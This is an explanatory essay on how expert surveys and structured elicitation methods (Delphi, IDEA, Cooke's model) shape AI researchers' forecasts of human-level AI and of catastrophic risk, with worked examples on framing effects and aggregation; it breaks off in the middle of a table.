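# Structured Expert Elicitation and One-Shot Surveys of AI Researchers: What the Structure Adds

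## What surveys and structured protocols do

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists to estimate numbers that nobody can yet measure, such as the size of an animal population ten years from now or the year in which a new technology will arrive. The simplest form is a one-shot survey, a questionnaire that each respondent answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers. Structured elicitation follows a set procedure, with steps meant to reduce known errors in judgment. The organisers may show experts a summary of each other's answers and let them revise, ask for written reasons, break the question into parts, or check how well each expert does on questions with known answers. Ecologists, food-safety agencies and the nuclear industry all use such procedures. Much of what the public hears about AI researchers' expectations comes from one-shot surveys.

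The difference matters because people quote the resulting numbers without the questions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected responses for the best-known series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest wave, the researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. HLMI means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should be close together. But someone writing in 2026 could cite this survey to say that human-level AI is either sixteen or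 more than seventy years away.

Accurate summaries of the same survey can also give very different figures for the danger from AI. In the 2023 wave, the median probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated from the survey data that the mean was 16.2% and that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

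### A one-shot survey, from invitation to median

The 2023 wave is a good example because its organisers took more care than most. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, listed everyone who had published in the past year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and wrote to the roughly 20,000 people whose addresses they could find. With a list like this, organisers do not have to pick the experts themselves, which could easily favour people whose views they already know.

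People with strong opinions about AI risk could skew the results if they answer more often than everyone else. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology describes several countermeasures. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. To raise the response rate among everyone contacted, AI Impacts announced the survey beforehand, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. In total, 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted, and 95% of participants finished the survey.

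The other 85% did not answer. AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many of them and found that researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Those in this group who did respond expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a fuller response from the group would have made the published timelines shorter and the risk estimates higher. The fixed list also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because they publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. This gap widened in the 2024 wave.

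Before the survey went out, AI Impacts had test respondents take it while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant, to catch misreadings. In the survey itself, the software assigned questions at random, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample. This let the organisers cover more topics in about 15 minutes and give different versions of a question to comparable groups. For the timing questions, half of the respondents got the fixed-years framing, in which they gave the probability of the event happening by each of several future years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead). The other half got the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they gave the years by which the probability of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

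Either way, every respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Turning 1,714 such sets into one date for HLMI took two steps:

1. For each respondent, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, from a family called gamma distributions, through the three points. The curve gives that person's implied probability of HLMI by any year.
2. They averaged the curves: for each year, they took the mean of all respondents' probabilities. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047.

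The 2047 figure is often reported as a median, for instance in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It is the median of the averaged curve, not the middle one of 1,714 answers. A respondent who puts only 20% on HLMI by 2100 pulls the average down in every year before then, and the middle-ranked respondent need not have named 2047. For the extinction figure, AI Impacts did report the middle answer.

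This process omits a lot by design. Respondents do not learn what the others think or why, do not have to give reasons for their numbers, and cannot revise them. The organisers do not know which respondents forecast well, and Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. AI Impacts reasonably cites similar figures as evidence that campaigners did not dominate the survey, but the figures also mean that the typical published answer is a quick reaction from someone who works on something else.

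### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey devised Delphi, the oldest of the common remedies, at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s for a military problem. *The Delphi method*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes the usual procedure. A facilitator assembles a panel, typically 5 to 20 people with varied expertise, and each sends in a forecast with reasons. The panellists stay anonymous throughout so that rank and force of personality cannot sway the group, as they do in meetings. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the forecasts and reasons, which helps mainly by showing experts facts or arguments they may have missed. Everyone may then revise their forecast, so anyone who made a plain mistake can correct it without embarrassment. After two or three rounds (more would drive people away), the facilitator averages the final forecasts,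 usually with equal weights.

According to OTexts, the facilitator repeats the rounds until the spread of answers has shrunk to a satisfactory level. The facilitator can see the spread immediately, but it may take decades to find out whether the forecast was right.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends Delphi to companies trying to build human-level AI, partly because experts can take part remotely and anonymously. Modern panels can also be far larger than the textbook size. In late 2025, the research group MIT FutureTech asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk over three rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

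The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant of Delphi. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) described it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* for conservation scientists, who often have to advise on species with little data. Each expert first investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate, so that nobody anchors on the first number spoken. The facilitator then shows the estimates to the group, and the experts discuss them. Discussion helps clear up different readings of the question, which a written summary can miss. It can also let the loudest person sway the group, so the experts make their second estimates privately too. The facilitator combines these arithmetically instead of asking the group to agree on a number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*,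 followed IDEA to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. They asked each expert for a most likely value and an interval around it, which shows how uncertain the expert is.

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Delphi and IDEA, in their basic forms, weight experts equally, so a poor judge counts as much as a good one. In Cooke's model, the analyst first asks questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, the experts give a range as well as a central value. An expert whose ranges often miss the true value is overconfident, while one whose ranges are extremely wide is rarely wrong but tells the analyst little. The analyst uses this record, not reputation or seniority, to weight the experts' answers to the real question, and some experts may get no weight. The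 experts need not meet or see each other's answers, so the model does not by itself give them facts that only some of them know. It also requires test questions that resemble the real one, which are much easier to find for the failure rate of a valve than for the arrival of HLMI.

### Five ways for an answer to be good

Claims that a procedure "improves" expert judgment conflate at least five properties, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

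An answer is steady under rewording if people give the same figure when the phrasing or answer format changes but the event does not. If the figure changes, that is a framing effect. ESPAI's timing answers showed a framing effect in 2023, when the fixed-years framing implied a wait for HLMI twice as long as the fixed-probabilities framing did.

ESPAI is not built to measure whether people give the same answer when asked again, because its organisers invite a fresh list of authors for each wave. When the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 wave to 2047 in the 2023 wave, some researchers had presumably changed their minds, but the membership of the sample had changed too. Grace and colleagues checked one part of this and found that authors from the two original conferences answered much like the full, enlarged sample. Comparing people's answers over time also requires keeping the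 question the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that did this for a panel sample by mirroring the 2016 question. Its other respondents got different years and a newer definition of HLMI, which required machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Giving the same answer twice is only a virtue if nothing relevant has happened in between. A forecaster who kept the same date after the release of ChatGPT may have been consistent or may not have been paying attention.

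Delphi facilitators monitor how closely the group agrees. Wide disagreement says something about accuracy, since if answers to one question run from 0% to 70%, most of them cannot be near the truth, though their average still might be. Close agreement is less informative, because people can agree for bad reasons. Kauk put ESPAI's extinction question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with about a fifth of the researchers' spread. Kauk does not take this as a sign that the models are more accurate. Their answers probably reflect shared training data, which include published polls of experts, so the 241 answers may amount to rather few independent opinions. A human panel has the same problem if its members have all read the same few essays.

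Coherent answers obey the rules of probability. For example, an event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. ESPAI's 2023 wave has a small violation of this rule. One group of respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and their median was 5%. A different group gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The groups' answers were also closer than the medians make them look. In the first group 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 51% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. This small difference doubled the median because people answer in round numbers.

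The last property is accuracy, or how close the answer is to what happens. It is the property most readers care about and the hardest to check, since nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, and people checked it.) Because accuracy can't yet be measured for the questions of most interest, it is always tempting to report agreement or steadiness instead.

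To see how far apart they can be, suppose five experts estimate the number of years until an event that is in fact 10 years away.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 8 | 12 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 32 |
| Final answer | 18 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 20 | 7 |

Between the rounds the facilitator tells them that the mean is 21 years, and all five move towards it. The range shrinks from 32 years to 7, which counts as a success under Delphi's stopping rule. But the median has moved from 15 to 20, further from the truth, and the two experts who were nearly right have abandoned their answers. The average individual error has still fallen slightly, from 11.8 years to 11, because D and E started far from the truth and moved closer. A researcher who reported only individual errors would therefore conclude that the feedback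 had helped, even though it made the panel's median less accurate.

For forecasts stated as probabilities, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. With $p_i$ for the probability on question $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

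A lower Brier score is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to an event that does not, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$. The Brier score is their average, 0.065. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. One who gives the same two events 100% and 60% scores 0.18, entirely because of the second forecast.

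The score squares the error so that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, the expected penalty for stating 70% is 0.21. Stating 100% would raise it to 0.30, and stating 50% would raise it to 0.25.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which is a problem for forecasts of AI extinction risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, a structured exercise with 169 experts and superforecasters, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%. If humanity survives the century, the two answers will have Brier scores of 0.0009 and 0.00001. Both are close to zero, the best possible score, so one extinction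 question could never show which group had judged the risk better.

### How to tell whether a protocol adds anything

The easiest comparison, between a structured exercise and a survey of other people, cannot isolate the effect of the structure. AI experts in the XPT gave an estimate of 3%, compared with 5% in ESPAI, but the two groups were different people and answered different questions. XPT participants gave a probability of extinction by 2100, while the ESPAI question had no end date and included severe disempowerment short of extinction. ESPAI respondents also spent about fifteen minutes on an entire questionnaire, far less than the tournament demanded. Any of these differences could account for the gap of two percentage points, as could the tournament's exchange of arguments.

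The choice of participants alone can matter more than that. The superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the same tournament, under the same procedure, and their medians were 0.38% and 3%, a factor of eight apart.

Experts in MIT FutureTech's Delphi judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 if nothing further was done about them. Those figures are higher than ESPAI's 5% and cover a much shorter period, whereas the other structured exercise produced figures lower than ESPAI's. This doesn't show that structure both lowers and raises estimates of risk, because the Delphi also counted outcomes far less severe than extinction. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers defined a catastrophic outcome as one with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion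 in losses or comparable harm. A severe enough cyberattack would meet that definition without causing human extinction.

A better comparison is between each expert's first and final answers within one panel. The people and the question are the same, which removes the largest confounds, but other influences remain. The experts had more time, and a second attempt might have been better even without feedback. AI also moves fast, so news may have come out between rounds. Some panellists will have left, and if the bored or unpersuaded leave first, the final average comes from a different group, so the comparison should use only those who answered both times. The first answers are also not quite equivalent to survey answers. An expert who knows that colleagues will read the reasons may take more care from the start, in which case the change between rounds understates the procedure's effect.

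Random assignment deals with most of this. The organisers draw one pool of experts, give everyone the same questions, and randomly assign each expert to a procedure. ESPAI already does this for question wording. Its framing results are hard to dismiss because respondents were randomly assigned to questions with fixed years or fixed probabilities. The organisers could test feedback the same way by dividing their pool into two groups at random and having both answer twice, a week apart. During the week, only one group would see the panel's answers and reasons. Both would have the extra time and the same week's news, so any difference between their second answers would be due to the feedback, apart from chance and uneven dropout.

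Such experiments need many participants because panellists who see each other's answers influence each other, so their final answers are not independent evidence. Two hundred experts who answer a survey alone provide two hundred observations, but in panels of ten they provide something closer to twenty. Showing a gain in accuracy also requires questions whose outcomes become known while researchers are still tracking them. In practice, this means testing the procedure on short-range questions and then arguing that the benefit carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

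## How far the wording moves AI researchers' answers

Different versions of ESPAI's questions drew very different answers. In 2023, changing the answer format moved the 50% date for HLMI by seventeen years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date for human-level AI by almost seventy years. The published dates also depend on how the organisers combined the answers, a step respondents never saw.

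### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

Everyone who answered the HLMI question read the same text, which Grace and colleagues reproduce. It defined HLMI and included instructions to ignore aspects of tasks for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

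Half of the respondents then answered with fixed probabilities and half with fixed years, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (The other timing questions used 50 years as the last date. The 40 was a slip in the 2016 survey, and the organisers kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.)

The fixed-probabilities answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, while the fixed-years answers imply a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 pools the two groups, of 875 and 837 people, so it depends partly on the decision to split the sample evenly. If AI Impacts had surveyed the same population of researchers using only one format, the published date would have been about 2040 or about 2057.

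Curve fitting does not explain the difference, which also appears in the raw answers listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts. With fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. With fixed years, the median probability was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The median answers put a 10% chance at 5 years in one format and 10 years in the other. The formats also differed on a much narrower question, when machines could replace retail salespeople. With fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or earlier as the date for a 50% chance.

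Why this happens is unclear. Perhaps asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely suggests that there is such a year and that it is not absurdly far away. Someone asked instead for the probability of HLMI by each of three fixed years can easily answer 5% every time.

Some people also misread the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues discarded 117 answers, from 67 people, in which the three probabilities added up to 100%. On another question, the same people had given probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something has happened *by* a date cannot fall. They had apparently divided 100% among the dates. If someone means a 10% chance in the first period, 30% in the second and 60% in the third, the chance by the last date is 100%, but the analysis would use 60%. This mistake makes a forecast look later than it is. The filter probably missed some cases, but it caught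 few, and I don't expect the ones it missed to account for a doubling.

Trends between waves are more trustworthy than the dates, because each wave used both formats. Among fixed-probabilities respondents alone, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shortened by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17 years. Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers before averaging. Even the 34-year wait in the 2023 fixed-years group was shorter than the 37-year wait from both formats combined in 2022. So researchers probably did come to expect HLMI sooner, though the date they expect remains uncertain.

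### Tasks against occupations, in every wave

A separate group, 774 people in 2023, answered the question about full automation of labor. Like the HLMI question, it excluded jury service and included the instruction about feasibility. The dates below combine both answer formats.

| Responses collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
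| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, who give the 2016 wave's date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in an appendix. The figures for the last wave, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio (2026). Portfolio also gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 wave, which may reflect slight rounding or recalculation of the series. In the last wave, 10% of the people invited responded, down from 15% the year before. The organisers analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing people they had invited by mistake.

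The same surveys show different trends in opinion depending on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later, which on its own would suggest that researchers were becoming more sceptical. But only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so part of that change may be noise. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, and the gap between them has nearly halved.

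The gap is also much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, a difference of ten years.

### Can full automation come after HLMI?

The later date for FAOL looks like a mistake in reasoning. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Occupations consist of tasks.
2. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too.
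3. So FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

In terms of probability, if HLMI guarantees FAOL, then for every year $t$,

$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) \ge P(\text{HLMI by } t).$$

The probability of FAOL must then reach 50% first or at the same time, but in all four waves it reached 50% more than half a century later. Although different people answered the two questions, random groups of this size should not differ by decades if their members all have coherent views on what they take to be the same event.

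Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They offer several explanations other than a simple framing effect, each of which is an objection to a different part of the argument.

**Perhaps people do not read occupations as bundles of tasks, though the wording gives this reading little support.** A surgeon operates, but also decides whether to operate, reassures the family and takes over when something goes wrong. A respondent might take "tasks" to mean separate pieces of work with clear instructions, like those used to test AI systems, and think that a job needs something more to hold the pieces together. In that case, the first premise is false and the later date for FAOL is coherent. But HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, and deciding whether to operate is naturally one of them. The FAOL question even refers to an occupation as a task, in the phrase "machines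 could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply".

People may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. Hospitals could take decades to replace surgeons with machines that were already better. Professional readers make this mistake: Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which the question rules out. If researchers who have studied the survey can misread it, respondents with sixteen minutes for the whole questionnaire surely can. Their answers would then be reasonable forecasts of a different event. (Loose restatement causes trouble elsewhere too. The Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the XPT, had to correct a result from its LEAP panel that it had presented as the probability of rapid AI progress. According to an update on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the question had asked what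 share of panellists would later say that such progress had happened.)

**Perhaps the FAOL group allowed for disasters.** Only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science. Anyone who expects a world war or a global ban on AI research could therefore consistently give FAOL a later date. The premises about tasks and occupations could both be true, but the two forecasts would rest on different assumptions.

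The raw answers allow a rough check on how much this could explain. Suppose, generously, that any major disruption stops AI progress altogether, and that people otherwise expect HLMI and FAOL together. Then

$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) = P(\text{no disruption by } t) \times P(\text{HLMI by } t \mid \text{no disruption}).$$

In Adamczewski's figures for the fixed-years format, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the missing instruction explained the whole gap, the chance of no disruption would be 12.3/34.7, or 35%, so respondents would have to expect a 65% chance that some disaster halts AI within 20 years. The answers for 10 years, 18.3% and 6.0%, would require a 67% chance of disaster within 10 years. It is hard to believe that any large group of AI researchers expects this, and the chance of a disaster within 10 years cannot exceed the chance within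 20. The missing instruction may explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

**Perhaps earlier questions changed the answer.** Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and forecast that too. A respondent who had put that occupation in 2120 couldn't consistently put all occupations in 2050. The HLMI group wasn't asked comparable questions first and may never have thought about the hardest task.

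Under this alternative, both premises can be true, and people who accept them could still give incoherent answers because the FAOL group had thought about the difficult cases and the HLMI group had not. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Thinking of hard cases may correct a careless first impression, or it may make people dwell on obstacles that will turn out to be easy to overcome. The respondents' choices for the last occupation to be automated don't inspire much confidence, since the largest category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own profession.

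I find the warm-up the most plausible of these explanations, but it probably does not work through the final occupation alone. In Grace and colleagues' chart of all the milestones, the 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers also fall after the date for HLMI. Respondents know which tasks AI research involves, yet as a group they gave a later date for automating it than for automating every task. Naming a specific occupation seems to be enough to make respondents give a later date.

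AI Impacts could separate the effect of the wording from that of the warm-up by randomly dividing respondents into four groups. Two groups would get the question about tasks and two the question about occupations, and within each pair only one group would first forecast specific jobs. All four would get the same instruction about disruption. If the warm-up is responsible, people who forecast specific jobs first would give late dates for tasks as well. In the existing questions, the occupation wording always comes with the warm-up, so collecting more answers can't separate the two effects.

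ESPAI contains a third, cruder estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't establish that the HLMI estimate is more accurate, because reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is much easier than reaching it in everything. Grace and colleagues note that there is no clear relationship between the two.

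### From three answers to one date

The headline dates also depend on choices that the organisers make after the survey closes. The gamma curve $F$ that AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers has two adjustable numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$. Each answer pairs a number of years $t_i$ with a probability $p_i$, and the software picks the shape and scale that minimize the squared error:

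$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i - F(t_i; k, \theta)\bigr)^2.$$

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. For example, someone who gave the median fixed-years answers would put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. A gamma curve that comes close to the last two points gives about 16% at 10 years, and bringing that down to 10% makes the curve miss one of the others.

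The fitted curve sometimes matches a respondent's answers badly. Adamczewski shows a respondent who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, where the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The method allows this because it measures error as the difference between probabilities, which here is only ten percentage points. But the odds went from 9 to 1 to thousands to 1. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor, though most are acceptable. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points exactly, he was surprised to find that the combined forecast barely changed.

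How to combine the curves matters much more. Instead of taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, one could take the median. Suppose that three researchers give these probabilities of HLMI:

| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 25% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 85% | 96% |
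| Researcher C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Mean | 12% | 27% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 85% | 96% |

The median is the answer of B, the middle researcher, and reaches 50% after 30 years. The mean takes 40 years because C's near-zero probabilities lower it. The gap is wider at 80%, which the median passes before year 60 and the mean takes more than a century to reach. If C decides that HLMI is impossible and answers 0% for every year, the median doesn't change, but the mean can never rise above 67% and so never reaches 80%.

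The median ignores how extreme the outlying views are. This helps if C has misunderstood the question, but it discards useful information if C knows something the others don't. The median also tends to make a divided group look confident. The mean preserves the disagreement, but readers can easily mistake that disagreement for a typical expert's uncertainty.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be far worse. ESPAI's analysts entered "never" as 100,000,000 years, so in the fixed-probabilities format the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, although the median is 70. Three "never" answers among about 380 people would be enough to produce that mean. Even without such codes, long waits dominate an average. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when HLMI would be 50% likely, using a similar instruction about disruption. *Future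 progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a median answer of 2040 and a mean of 2081.

Adamczewski's main proposal is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pool the answers, with equal weight on each. Together with the median and the flexible curves, this gives noticeably different dates from the same 2023 data:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
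| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation for FAOL gives 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The mean puts the 80% date at 2843 because a sizeable minority thinks the event is very far off or will never happen. When he analysed the questions separately, his median method gave 50% dates close to the published ones, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from pooling the questions. Switching from the mean to the median mainly changes the early and late parts of the forecast. He describes his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

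Adamczewski argues for pooling because people will quote a single number anyway, and separate results let them pick the one they like. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. One objection is that the pooled date of 2073 averages contradictory answers and is not close to what either group gave. Adamczewski replies that the published dates already pool answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, which also disagree. That is a fair point about consistency, but it is an equally good reason to publish all four combinations separately.

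Respondents also disagree widely, which the pooled figure does not show. For 2048, the middle half of individual forecasts ran from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. On FAOL, many respondents' curves are close to 0% in 2100 and many others are close to 100%, with few in between. Adamczewski concedes that some of this spread comes from wording rather than disagreement, and that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". I think the purist has a point, at least about the 50% date. Researchers clearly have views about AI, but many do not seem to have a date for human-level AI in mind before they are surveyed.

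### Four questions about catastrophe

The risk questions are less sensitive to wording than the timing questions, though they are not immune. Nearly everyone in the 2023 wave divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. Most of them also answered one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) together give these results:

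| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

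More than a third of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction whichever version of the question they were asked, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice between them. Answers were also lower with the time limit, as they should be, since a catastrophe within 100 years cannot be more likely than a catastrophe at any time.

The first row is harder to reconcile with the others. Its question assumes that HLMI exists, which should if anything raise the probability of disaster, and covers every extremely bad outcome. Yet its mean is well below the means for the direct questions. The difference can't come from a different sample, because the direct questions went to subsets of the same people. Some of them may not count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, if they imagine being well looked after. A simpler explanation is that the first question listed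 four other outcomes and required the probabilities to add up to 100%. People who have to assign probability to good, neutral and moderately bad futures have less left for the worst one, while people asked only about extinction aren't reminded of the alternatives.

The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the wording when comparing survey waves. On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

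In the 2024 wave, by contrast, Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Round numbers exaggerate the change here too. In 2023, 47% of respondents already answered 10% or more, so a rise of three percentage points in that share would have been enough to double the median. Over all three direct questions in the 2024 wave, 51% of answers were 10% or more. Concern probably rose somewhat but certainly did not double, and a lower response rate and a new list of authors could also have produced a change of this size.

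### Percentages against odds

All of these answers are percentages, which are an awkward scale for small risks. People who think something is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% without meaning to distinguish it from one in ten thousand. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a different format on members of the public, all of them college graduates, in an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. According to Grace and colleagues, people's estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when they saw example odds of other improbable events. A reduction of that size would turn a 5% risk into about 1 in 20 million.

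No difference between ESPAI's wordings is nearly this large. The lower estimates may reflect people's real views, because the scale let people express such low numbers, or the examples may equally have anchored them. Someone who has just read a list of one-in-a-million accidents may assume that the answer should look similar. The experiment shows that the public had no settled number in mind, but not which format brought people closer to the true risk.

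It is not known whether AI researchers would react in the same way. Grace and colleagues expect a smaller effect because their respondents have quantitative training and know the subject. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of very bad outcomes. On the direct extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about it and 5% among those who had thought little. If experience with small probabilities lowered people's estimates, the first group should have given the lower median. But this is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

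ESPAI could easily test this by splitting the respondents to the extinction question into three equal groups. One would answer in percentages, one in odds with no examples, and one in odds with examples. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the scale, and comparing the last two the effect of the examples. If the researchers' median fell by even a hundredth of the factor by which the public's did, it would go from 5% to 1 in 200,000.

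## Feedback rounds

A researcher who had no date for human-level AI in mind before the survey might give a better answer after seeing what a hundred colleagues said and why. Delphi and its variant IDEA use feedback rounds for this reason.

### When a second answer helps

Some of the benefit that people credit to panels comes from averaging and needs no feedback. If people misjudge a quantity in different directions, their errors partly cancel in the average, and organisers of one-shot surveys can average answers too. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, however many people answer.

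Feedback can correct misreadings of a question, which averaging the answers cannot do. Many of the 67 ESPAI respondents who apparently divided 100% among the years would presumably have noticed their mistake if they had seen a chart of their colleagues' answers and been able to revise their own.

Feedback can also move the panel towards the people who know most, but only if those people move less than the others. Suppose that $n$ experts give answers $x_i$ with mean $m$, and that each then moves a fraction $w_i$ of the way towards $m$. The new mean is

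$$m' = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(m - x_i).$$

If every expert moves the same fraction of the way toward the panel's mean, their changes cancel and the mean stays the same. The experts agree more, but the panel's estimate is no more accurate. It improves only if the people who pulled the mean away from the truth move further than the people who were right.

For example, suppose five ecologists estimate the number of nesting pairs in a seabird colony that has 100. Ecologist A counted the nests in a recent photograph, and the others extrapolate from old surveys.

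| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
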